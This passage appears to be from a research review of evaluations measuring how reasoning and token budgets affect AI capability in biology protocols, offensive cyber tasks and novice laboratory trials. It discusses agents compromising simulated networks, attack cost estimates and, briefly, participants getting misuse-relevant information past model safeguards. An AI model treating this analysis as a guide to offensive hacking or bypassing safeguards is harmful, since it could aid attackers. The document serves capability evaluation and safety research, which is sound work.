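| SciRecipe-Eval, planning | 44.1 | 34.1 |
| SciRecipe-Eval, troubleshooting | 35.2 | 17.6 |
| BioProBench, errors in protocols | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| BioProBench, putting steps in order | 45.7 | 48.9 |
| BioProBench, questions about protocols | 60.8 | 70.6 |

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5 on SciRecipe-Eval. GPT-4o scored 48.4, ahead of the reasoning models o1 (45.1) and o3 (41.8), and DeepSeek's V3 beat the company's reasoning model, R1, by about three points. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning models overthink and produce procedures too complicated for a working laboratory.

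The scoring gives reason to doubt this. A SciRecipe-Eval score is the average of nine measures, all of which reward resemblance to the reference answer. Four count shared words or phrases. One gives credit only if the answer has exactly the same number of steps as the reference, and another only if the actions are identical and in the same order. None tests whether a different procedure would work equally well.

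One of the paper's own examples shows the problem. The question asks for the steps to fix and stain clusters of cells, meaning to preserve them and then colour them for the microscope. The reference answer has four steps (wash, remove the liquid, incubate, wash) and never stains anything. o1 wrote 19 steps, including labelling the cells with antibodies, a common way of staining them. Its answer contains all four reference actions in the right order, but it gets nothing on the two strict measures. A more lenient measure of order uses this formula:

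order score = 2 × (length of the longest matching sequence) ÷ (steps in the answer + steps in the reference)

For o1, that is 2 × 4 ÷ (19 + 4), or about 35%. The paper presents this answer as a failure, although it arguably answers the question as written more completely than the reference answer does.

This kind of scoring probably penalises troubleshooting answers most, because a good one may check several possible causes when the reference lists only one. GPT-5 matched the reference's number of steps on 1.8% of the troubleshooting questions. The references may also favour GPT-5 Chat's style, because Sun and colleagues used that model to write their training data and built SciRecipe-Eval with a similar method. Style can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o beat GPT-5 Chat too.

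Length can still be a fault, because every unnecessary step uses time and materials and gives a novice another chance to make a mistake. On SciRecipe-Eval, reasoning models tend to write protocols that are less like the references, but nobody carried out the protocols, so the results don't show whether theirs work less often. The BioProBench results suggest that GPT-5 understood protocols at least as well as GPT-5 Chat did.

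### Adapting a protocol that scientists really changed

A better way to grade open-ended answers is to list the points a good one must cover. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *BenchBench-Protocol*, using records from Benchling, a company whose software biologists use to plan and record experiments. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own work, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Each task has a weighted list of these points, and at least two scientists with doctorates reviewed it.

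Nine models took the test with web access and reasoning at the highest setting. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models could search for published facts, so not knowing them is less likely to explain these low scores than it would be on a closed-book test.

After reading through the failures, Sivakumar and colleagues reported that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. The account of reasoning predicts this difference, but the support is modest because the reading was informal and no model was run with less reasoning for comparison. The grading may also account for some of the weakness. A scientist's choice can depend on which reagents and instruments were available,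 so a model may lose credit for suggesting a sensible alternative.

Always picking the best of ten answers would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 59.2% to 75.3% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 45.7% to 62.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied less, and its score would rise from 47.1% to 57.5%. These figures are upper limits because picking the best answer required the grading list. A scientist comparing ten plausible protocols would not have that list, and a novice would find it even harder to choose.

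Graders can disagree even when they use a careful grading list. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models, graded all the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks, scores rose by 5.7 points on average, and by 10.6 points for its own answers. The top four models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

The test has no human baseline, and Sivakumar and colleagues say that it doesn't directly measure whether a model improves laboratory results. Graders can check that an answer covers the points on the list, but not whether some other detail would ruin the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute tests selected protocols in a laboratory, which addresses this weakness but is far too slow to do for every answer.

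### Training small models on biology

Protocols are hard to grade, which also makes it hard to train models to write them, because reinforcement learning needs an automatic reward. Sun and colleagues used their text comparison as the reward for training Thoth, a model they built from Qwen3-8B. Its score on SciRecipe-Eval rose from 34.3 to 52.1, which was higher than the score of any of the much larger models they tested.

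That lead is weak evidence of skill, because the training rewarded much the same things the test measures. When the researchers removed the step-count part of the reward, the share of answers with the right number of steps fell from 53% to 10%. Thoth also improved on BioProBench, but its training had included BioProBench tasks. It beat its starting model by an average of 10.87% on three broader biomedical tests, which is better evidence that it learned something general.

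*BioAlchemy* avoids the problem by training on questions with answers that a program can check. Its developers generated 345,000 such questions, mostly multiple choice, from about 77,700 research articles. They found that existing training sets were a poor match for current research. Computational biology featured in 45% of recent papers in their sample, but in under 1% of the biology questions in a large set drawn from textbooks. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.12% higher than its starting model on biology benchmarks.

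The starting model could already reason, so this gain came from more training on biology rather than from adding reasoning. ProtocolQA was one of the tests, but the overall figure doesn't show whether protocol scores rose. Training on questions with a single checkable answer may also improve a model's understanding of experiments more than its ability to design them. To reward a model for writing protocols that work, a developer would have to run them in a laboratory, and reinforcement learning typically needs many thousands of scored attempts.

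## How token budgets change performance in offensive security

If the earlier account is right, reasoning should help most in offensive security, where an agent quickly finds out whether a command worked. An agent can use extra computation to think longer before each command or to run more commands. Tests that switch thinking on and off mainly measure the benefit of longer thought, while tests that raise the token budget mainly measure the benefit of running more commands.

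### Thinking on and off

The July 2025 risk report that compared both modes in biology and chemistry also compared them on two hacking tests. Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Each model tried every challenge once, with a limit of 30 messages. PACEBench has 15 scenarios based on real software flaws, and some scenarios involve several machines or a firewall. Each model had up to 150 steps per attempt and five attempts per scenario. The table gives scores in percent.

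| Model | Cybench, thinking off → on | PACEBench, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8b | 0.0 → 5.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 5.0 → 17.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 → 22.5 | 41.7 → 41.7 |

With thinking on, the three models solved 18 Cybench challenges between them, up from 10. Qwen-3-32b accounted for five of the eight extra solutions and Claude for one. On PACEBench, Claude had the highest score in the report, and thinking did not change it. But a model needed only one success in five attempts to pass, so the score may miss a gain in Claude's reliability. Qwen-3-32b's ten points may come from only a few scenarios.

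Thinking improved the models' hacking more than their security knowledge. With thinking on, Qwen-3-8b went from solving no Cybench challenges to solving two, but it did worse on three of four knowledge tests. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model use what it knows, although two challenges are very little evidence.

The same report gives conflicting Cybench scores for DeepSeek's chat model V3 and reasoning model R1. Its conclusion lists 25% for V3 and 7.5% for R1 as evidence that reasoning helps, but its results table lists 10% for V3 and 25% for R1. The table is almost certainly right, since only its figures support the argument.

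Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with thinking on in another test, *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), scoring 78.40 overall compared with 81.65 with thinking off. The overall score averages eight tasks, most of which concern defence or knowledge, such as spotting phishing messages. About 90% of the gap comes from a single task, in which the model tries to take over a simulated network. Claude took over every machine in all five runs with thinking off, but an average of 77% of them with thinking on. On a second, more regular network, it took over every machine in both modes and needed fewer steps with thinking on (43 instead of 50). Because most of the gap comes from five runs of one task, the lower score is weak evidence that thinking hurts performance.

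Zhang and colleagues also told nine chat models to think step by step before each action. Seven did better on the simulated networks. GPT-4o gained 17 points, but Llama 3.1 70B lost almost as many. On the other tasks, four models improved and five got worse. Thinking before each step seems to help more with interactive hacking than with answering security questions, but the benefit varies a lot between models.

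### What a larger budget buys

All of these tests stopped agents fairly early, as did OpenAI's CTF tests of o1, which allowed 60 rounds of tool use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular that let agents continue for much longer. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit in its earlier tests, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, their software condensed an agent's history as it grew.

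Until late 2025, larger budgets had seldom helped much, because agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models kept improving. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no solution at 10 million tokens but did have one by 50 million. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds 5.4 percentage points. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens would raise success to about 10%, but gaining the same 5.4 points from a budget of 25 million would take another 25 million tokens. If each doubling kept adding that much, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. The curve must flatten eventually,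 because success can't exceed 100%.

AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* suggests why the curve has this shape. Across 78 hacking challenges and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Each larger budget therefore allows agents to complete another group of longer tasks.

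These budgets are affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a hard challenge has these results:

| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | $2 | 1% | $200 |
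| 25 million tokens | $5 | 10% | $50 |
| 50 million tokens | $10 | 16% | $62.50 |

A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would estimate the cost of solving this challenge at four times what it needs to be. Beyond 25 million tokens, the extra money goes mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that cost fell and then rose in this way on their own difficult challenges, but warned that they had run too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. The exact token budget that minimizes cost is therefore uncertain.

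### Where extra budget stops helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from AISI, compared hacking with other kinds of work. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on command-line tasks, software repair, mathematics, academic questions and health questions. Each attempt allowed up to 999 submitted answers and 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right or, on the health questions, how many points it had earned. In the rest, they told it only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition, and software stopped an attempt if the model kept submitting the same answer.

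The team added results from two earlier sets of hacking tests. In the first, ten models, from o3 in April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, tried 71 CTF challenges with up to 50 million tokens. In the second, five tried The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI built, with up to 100 million tokens.

On the CTF challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. Newer models reached higher scores and gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. They solved harder challenges, succeeded more consistently and needed fewer tokens.

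McFadyen and colleagues counted a challenge as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. If training raised a model's success rate per attempt from 5% to 50%, its chance of meeting that standard would rise from 2% to 81%. Solving harder challenges could therefore reflect new ability or greater reliability, so the results don't settle the dispute over which of these training adds.

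On the health questions, by contrast, larger budgets barely helped. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points on the hardest part of HealthBench, and every model had levelled off within the usual budget. The models had no tools for these questions and no way to test their advice.

Yet the models could write better answers than this suggests. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten shorter attempts and counted the best one, the share of health questions that met their passing mark rose from 50% to 78%. Scores fell when they counted a model's last answer instead of its best, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Working longer on one answer didn't help much, and the models were poor at recognising which answer was best, as a person asking for medical advice would be.

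Scores on some written questions also rise with the token budget, so the contrast with hacking isn't complete. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scores rose by 12 points as the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, though the models again had no tools. From the earlier account, we would expect a smaller gain on closed-book questions. Some of the gain may come from guessing, because an attempt counted as correct if any of its submissions was right.

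### Knowing when an attack has worked

In the CTF and cyber-range tests, the agent received automatic confirmation when it succeeded but no hints about partial progress. Such feedback can make a token budget look more useful than it would be otherwise. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting multiple answers added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't.

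Feedback mattered less on the command-line tasks, which are the closest to hacking. Repeated submissions added 12 points with feedback and 8 without, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. The hacking curves would therefore probably still rise without feedback, but McFadyen and colleagues could not check this because all the hacking attempts had it.

A real attacker can often tell from the target that a step has worked, for example when a protected file becomes readable. The attacker is less likely to learn whether the file is a decoy, whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, or whether the access will last. CTF solvers rarely face these questions, because they have succeeded once they find the hidden string.

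### Attacks on whole networks

A CTF challenge usually tests one or two skills in isolation, whereas the cyber range The Last Ones requires an agent to complete 32 steps across a simulated corporate network to copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, March 2026) reports gains of up to 59% on the range when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens. That figure measures how far agents got, not how often they finished, because the range gives credit for partial progress.

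According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since completed The Last Ones, Mythos Preview in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts per model, the gap on The Last Ones could easily be chance. But completing either range at all is a large change from July 2025, when every model tested on PACEBench failed a scenario that linked just three software flaws.

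AISI reported that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with AISI's former limit of 2.5 million would therefore have recorded no completed attacks. More tokens don't help every model, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models McFadyen and colleagues studied, made little progress and stopped improving well before 100 million tokens.

Two ranges can't show how much success depends on the particular network. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically built 1,148 ranges, each with three vulnerable machines that an agent had to compromise in order. It tested four models, allowing 300 turns and one hour per attempt. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did best, completing 55.7% of the ranges when told which services to target and which known flaws they had, but only 15.4% when given just a starting address and an objective. Much of the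 difficulty evidently lies in finding the weakness.

Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47.0% of the attempts that got into the network by compromising the first machine failed later. Success fell by about ten points as the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to 50, while the typical number of tool calls rose by 51–74%. This resembles the earlier finding that agents get stuck investigating machines with no weakness.

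The time limit probably caused some of these failures. On the largest networks, Kimi K3's median attempt lasted 57 of the 60 minutes allowed. Jiang and colleagues did not test longer attempts, so it is unclear how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with more time.

### How quickly the limit is moving

AISI summarises progress with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

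In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months for hacking tasks. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and that it was unclear whether this marked a new, faster trend.

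The estimated growth rate also depends on the token budget. In its later analysis, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period and an earlier set of models. For the best models, the larger budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

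The 14-hour figure is uncertain. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and AISI had warned that it could not calculate reliable horizons for them without that limit. When a model fails few of the tasks in a test, the results can show that its horizon is long but are not enough to estimate its length reliably.

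An independent estimate gives a similar rate of progress at a small budget. The research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With 2 million tokens, the best models the firm tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

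AISI dates the faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The timing suggests that reasoning may have contributed, but developers also improved their models' training data, programming skill and use of tools over the same period.

### Open models and the cost of an attack

Budgets matter more for misuse if attackers can get the same results from models they run themselves. In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested this in *Beyond Success Rate* by setting budgets in dollars. Their agents had three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges and could spend up to $2.10 per attempt.

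GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench's challenges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4%, and Kimi K3 solved 86.3%. In the July 2025 report, no model solved more than 25%, though the limit of 30 messages may have lowered those scores. The challenges have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on solutions.

DeepSeek V4 Flash compensated for weaker choices by making more tool calls, averaging 145 per attempt compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Some of its successes came after more than 800 calls. Because its tokens are cheap, each success still cost only $1.45, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers counted only successes that cost $0.80 or less, DeepSeek's score fell by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.8's fell by 19. GPT-5.5's fell by less than 3 because it had usually finished before spending that much.

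Kassianik and colleagues also tested the agents on defence by having them search a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated incidents. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers concluded that defence depends more on disciplined searching than on budget, because an agent that has missed the key record gains little from further searches.

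If that is generally true, cheaper computation will help attackers more than defenders. But the evidence is thin. Spending more than $0.80 raised GPT-5.5's score by 7 points in defence and 3 points in attack. The defensive questions are also old and public, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned half the available points without looking at the logs, so this test may be a poor measure of how well agents investigate a new incident.

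### Refusals and removed training data

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 106 of the 117 attempts (90.6%), so the score is almost no evidence of its competence. It solved the challenge in all of the other 11 attempts. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it scored 87.2%. The two runs were on different dates and other conditions may have changed, so verification may not account for the whole difference. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero.

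An attacker's token budget doesn't matter if the model refuses the task and the attacker can't get around the refusal. DeepSeek's two models refused none of the Cybench attempts, and the developer of an open-weight model has few ways besides refusals to limit misuse after release.

A developer can leave material about attacks out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some sensitive material about weapons when it trained o1. Filtering may do little to limit hacking, which draws heavily on general skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, notice an error and test an idea will be useful to an attacker even if it has read little about attacks. Some of the relevant knowledge appears in ordinary programming and defensive material, which developers have good reason to keep. Filtering may work better in biology, where success depends more on specific facts that a model can't work out by experiment.

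### Longer thought or more tool use

Only part of an agent's 50-million-token budget goes to reasoning, because the model rereads its history every time it acts and those tokens count toward the budget each time. If the history averages 100,000 tokens, 500 actions will use the whole budget even if the model writes very little at each one.

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, regardless of the total budget. A larger budget therefore allowed more rounds of acting, checking and correcting, but not longer reasoning before each action. They collected the hacking results under similar conditions, so those curves probably also reflect additional rounds rather than longer reasoning.

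The most direct comparison of reasoning effort in an agent comes from the defensive test, where Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at standard and high effort. High effort raised the score from 81.0% to 81.4% and cost 14% more. They did not make this comparison for attack. Results on attack tasks from Cybench and PACEBench suggest that thinking helps some models considerably and others hardly at all.

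Reasoning can still matter, because more tool calls help only if the model chooses them sensibly and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning may have taught newer models to do both. GPT-5.5 needed about a seventh as many calls as DeepSeek V4 Flash. But all ten models in AISI's CTF curves were reasoning models, so the curves can't show whether a chat model would use 50 million tokens as well. Running one model on the same challenges with thinking on and off, at several token budgets, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the budget.

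An attacker also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. On command-line tasks, dividing 10 million tokens among ten attempts, instead of using them all on one, raised the chance of at least one success from 66% to 72%. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the experiment, did better with a single long attempt. On long tasks, dividing the budget can leave every attempt with too few tokens to get past the early steps.

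### Simulated and defended targets

On a defended network, a failed attempt uses tokens and may also alert someone. According to Help Net Security, AISI concluded that its results do not show how models will perform against defended company systems. In PACEBench's July 2025 tests, a few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one. Those models are now old, and a firewall with fixed rules is much easier to probe repeatedly than a network with people watching it.

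Detection sharply reduces the value of persistence. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading a defender to shut the attacker out. With no defender, enough attempts would make success almost certain. With one, the chance of ever succeeding is:

0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 34%

No token budget can raise the chance of getting in any further. A model that succeeds on 51% of attempts would get in 91% of the time against the same defender. Being right early therefore matters much more against a defended target than in a CTF challenge, and the gains from a larger budget in CTF challenges will overstate the gains in a real attack. The exception is an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they break into. That attacker loses little when shut out of one network, because they can use the remaining budget on the next.

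## What trials with human participants found

A hacking agent can carry out an attack by itself, but most laboratory work still needs a person. In 2024, Luca Righetti objected that OpenAI had not tested whether its models could help novices. In summer 2025, he and the research nonprofit Active Site ran a large trial on that question.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received goals but no protocols or technical help.

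The tasks modelled the recovery of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The model group could use almost any model that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. At the start, these included reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, Anthropic's Claude 4 models (which can run with thinking on or off), and chat models such as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Participants switched between models as they liked, so the trial tested access to a range of models, not reasoning in particular.

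The table combines the intervals from the paper with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
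| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

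The interval excludes any gain above about seven points, well below the 15-point gain that subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected. They had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The interval barely allows for models having doubled the success rate, because doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6 points.

Models helped most with growing cells. People who had access to them succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. This difference is significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. If models had no real effect on any of five independent tasks, at least one would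 still show a significant difference about 23% of the time.

Because the data were sparse, the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the model group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next. Still, it is consistent with models helping people start tasks and get further in them, though not necessarily finish them.

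Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used more tokens were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Where the DNA task went wrong

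Assembling DNA was the only task on which the model group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them, which they could do at a computer. By the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so the bench work appeared to be the obstacle.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the original count was misleading because many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. It checked laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

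| Outcome for the model group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked, so the trial fairly tested the bench skills of only 29 people. If we count only those 29, the apparent success rate at the bench rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%).

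Both figures are based on the same successes, and neither shows what caused them. The 21% includes people who had the wrong DNA and would have failed however well they worked. The 41% covers only the 29 people who chose the right DNA. They weren't assigned it at random, so they may have been more careful or better at asking questions, which would also have helped them at the bench. With so few people, the 41% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

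As a rough estimate, if the other 31 participants had used the right pieces and method and had also succeeded 41% of the time, the model group would have had about 13 more successes, for a success rate of 32% instead of 16%. If those 31 lacked the skill to finish, choosing better pieces and methods would have added nothing.

It is also unclear how many of the wrong choices the models caused. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. But Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, so people without models may have made many of the same mistakes. The models' errors explain why people with access to them did not do better than the internet group, but do not show that the models made anyone do worse.

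### What improved between 2025 and 2026

According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they handle poorly written prompts much better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

Better reasoning is a plausible explanation for the improvement, because participants had the information needed to work out the right choice, and longer reasoning helped greatly on chemistry questions of that kind. But the 2025 participants already had some of the best reasoning models of the time, so access to reasoning models cannot explain the improvement. The newer models may reason more accurately, or they may be better at using software to search long DNA sequences, which the models tested on PhageBench struggled to read unaided.

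Newer models may also know more about laboratory methods or recall them more reliably. This would help most with choosing the method, which depends on published techniques. It would help less with picking out the right pieces, because the set was made for the trial and no model could have memorised it.

Handling poor prompts better is a different kind of improvement. A novice may leave out a file or a constraint without realising that it matters, and a model might answer anyway or reply with a question about what is missing. Reasoning could help a model detect the gap, but Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning sometimes turned a tentative guess into a confident wrong answer. Developers can also train models to reply with clarifying questions without making them reason for longer.

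Researchers could separate these explanations without recruiting anyone. They could give one 2026 model the novices' original prompts with thinking on and off, then repeat both runs with prompts that an expert had completed. If thinking helped only with the original prompts, its main benefit would be making up for what the novices left out. If it helped equally with both, better deduction would be the more likely cause. If the model did well in all four runs, the improvement probably came from its training. However, replaying prompts cannot show what a novice would have done with a better answer, because each answer in a real conversation affects the next question.

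### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. On this view, a model can explain a procedure but can't give a novice the manual skill or judgment to carry it out. OpenAI made a similar argument about o1 in 2024, saying that models could not replace hands-on skill.

The best evidence for a hands-on barrier is the gap between the models' abilities and the participants' results. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet novices who could consult it rarely finished the core tasks. Participants' preference for YouTube also suggests a hands-on barrier, because a video can show how to keep cells sterile or what healthy cells look like. The reanalysis only partly weakens this case, because 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed.

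The results for individual tasks fit less well with the view that models improve plans but leave bench work unchanged. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes sterile technique and visual judgement, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Models seemed to help most with this task, and they brought no gain in assembling DNA, which began with a computational problem. These results also count against the earlier prediction that people using a reasoning model would improve more at planning than at execution. Models may have helped more with growing cells because instructions for it are widely published.

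SecureBio has argued against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a whole protocol on time and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that many protocols tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

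Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms. Most of those people had teachers, though, and chose to study biology. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants worked without instruction. It supports SecureBio on individual skills, since within eight weeks 78% of the internet group could measure small volumes accurately and 55% could keep cells growing. Completing a whole workflow was much harder, and only 6.6% of the same group finished the three core tasks.

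Ho and Berg's cautions about laboratory trials apply here, since the results could overstate or understate what participants could do outside the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks, but participants had only 156 hours.

If SecureBio is right that novices can learn bench skills in weeks from videos and practice, inexperience offers little protection, but models also have less to add at that stage. They would help mainly with the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues agree is a real barrier, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure. Reasoning models have improved most at this skill in written tests, but the Active Site trial could not isolate it.

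A smaller trial was also inconclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten novices tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Those with access to an AI model did somewhat better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Novices working at a computer

Models from the same period gave novices far more help with written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology questions and projects, some for up to 13 hours. Those using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

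In one part of the study, ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. In the other, 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models. As in the laboratory trial, participants chose freely among the available models, which included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

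Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The comparison favoured the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On multiple-choice questions, a novice could have done well by pasting in the question and copying the answer. Novices who trusted their own judgement over the model's risked lowering their scores.

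This helps to explain why uplift was so much larger at the computer than in the laboratory. A benchmark question is written by an expert, includes all the necessary details and requires only a written answer. In the Active Site trial, participants had to work out what to ask, supply the relevant details, notice when an answer was wrong and then carry out the work. The fourfold figure measures how much better people answer questions when they have a model that can answer them. It can't be applied to laboratory work, where the pooled estimate was 1.4.

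The ratio is also large partly because the comparison group scored low. A rise from 5% to 20% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but would mean very different things for safety. Another worrying result is that 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

### Planning trials run by developers

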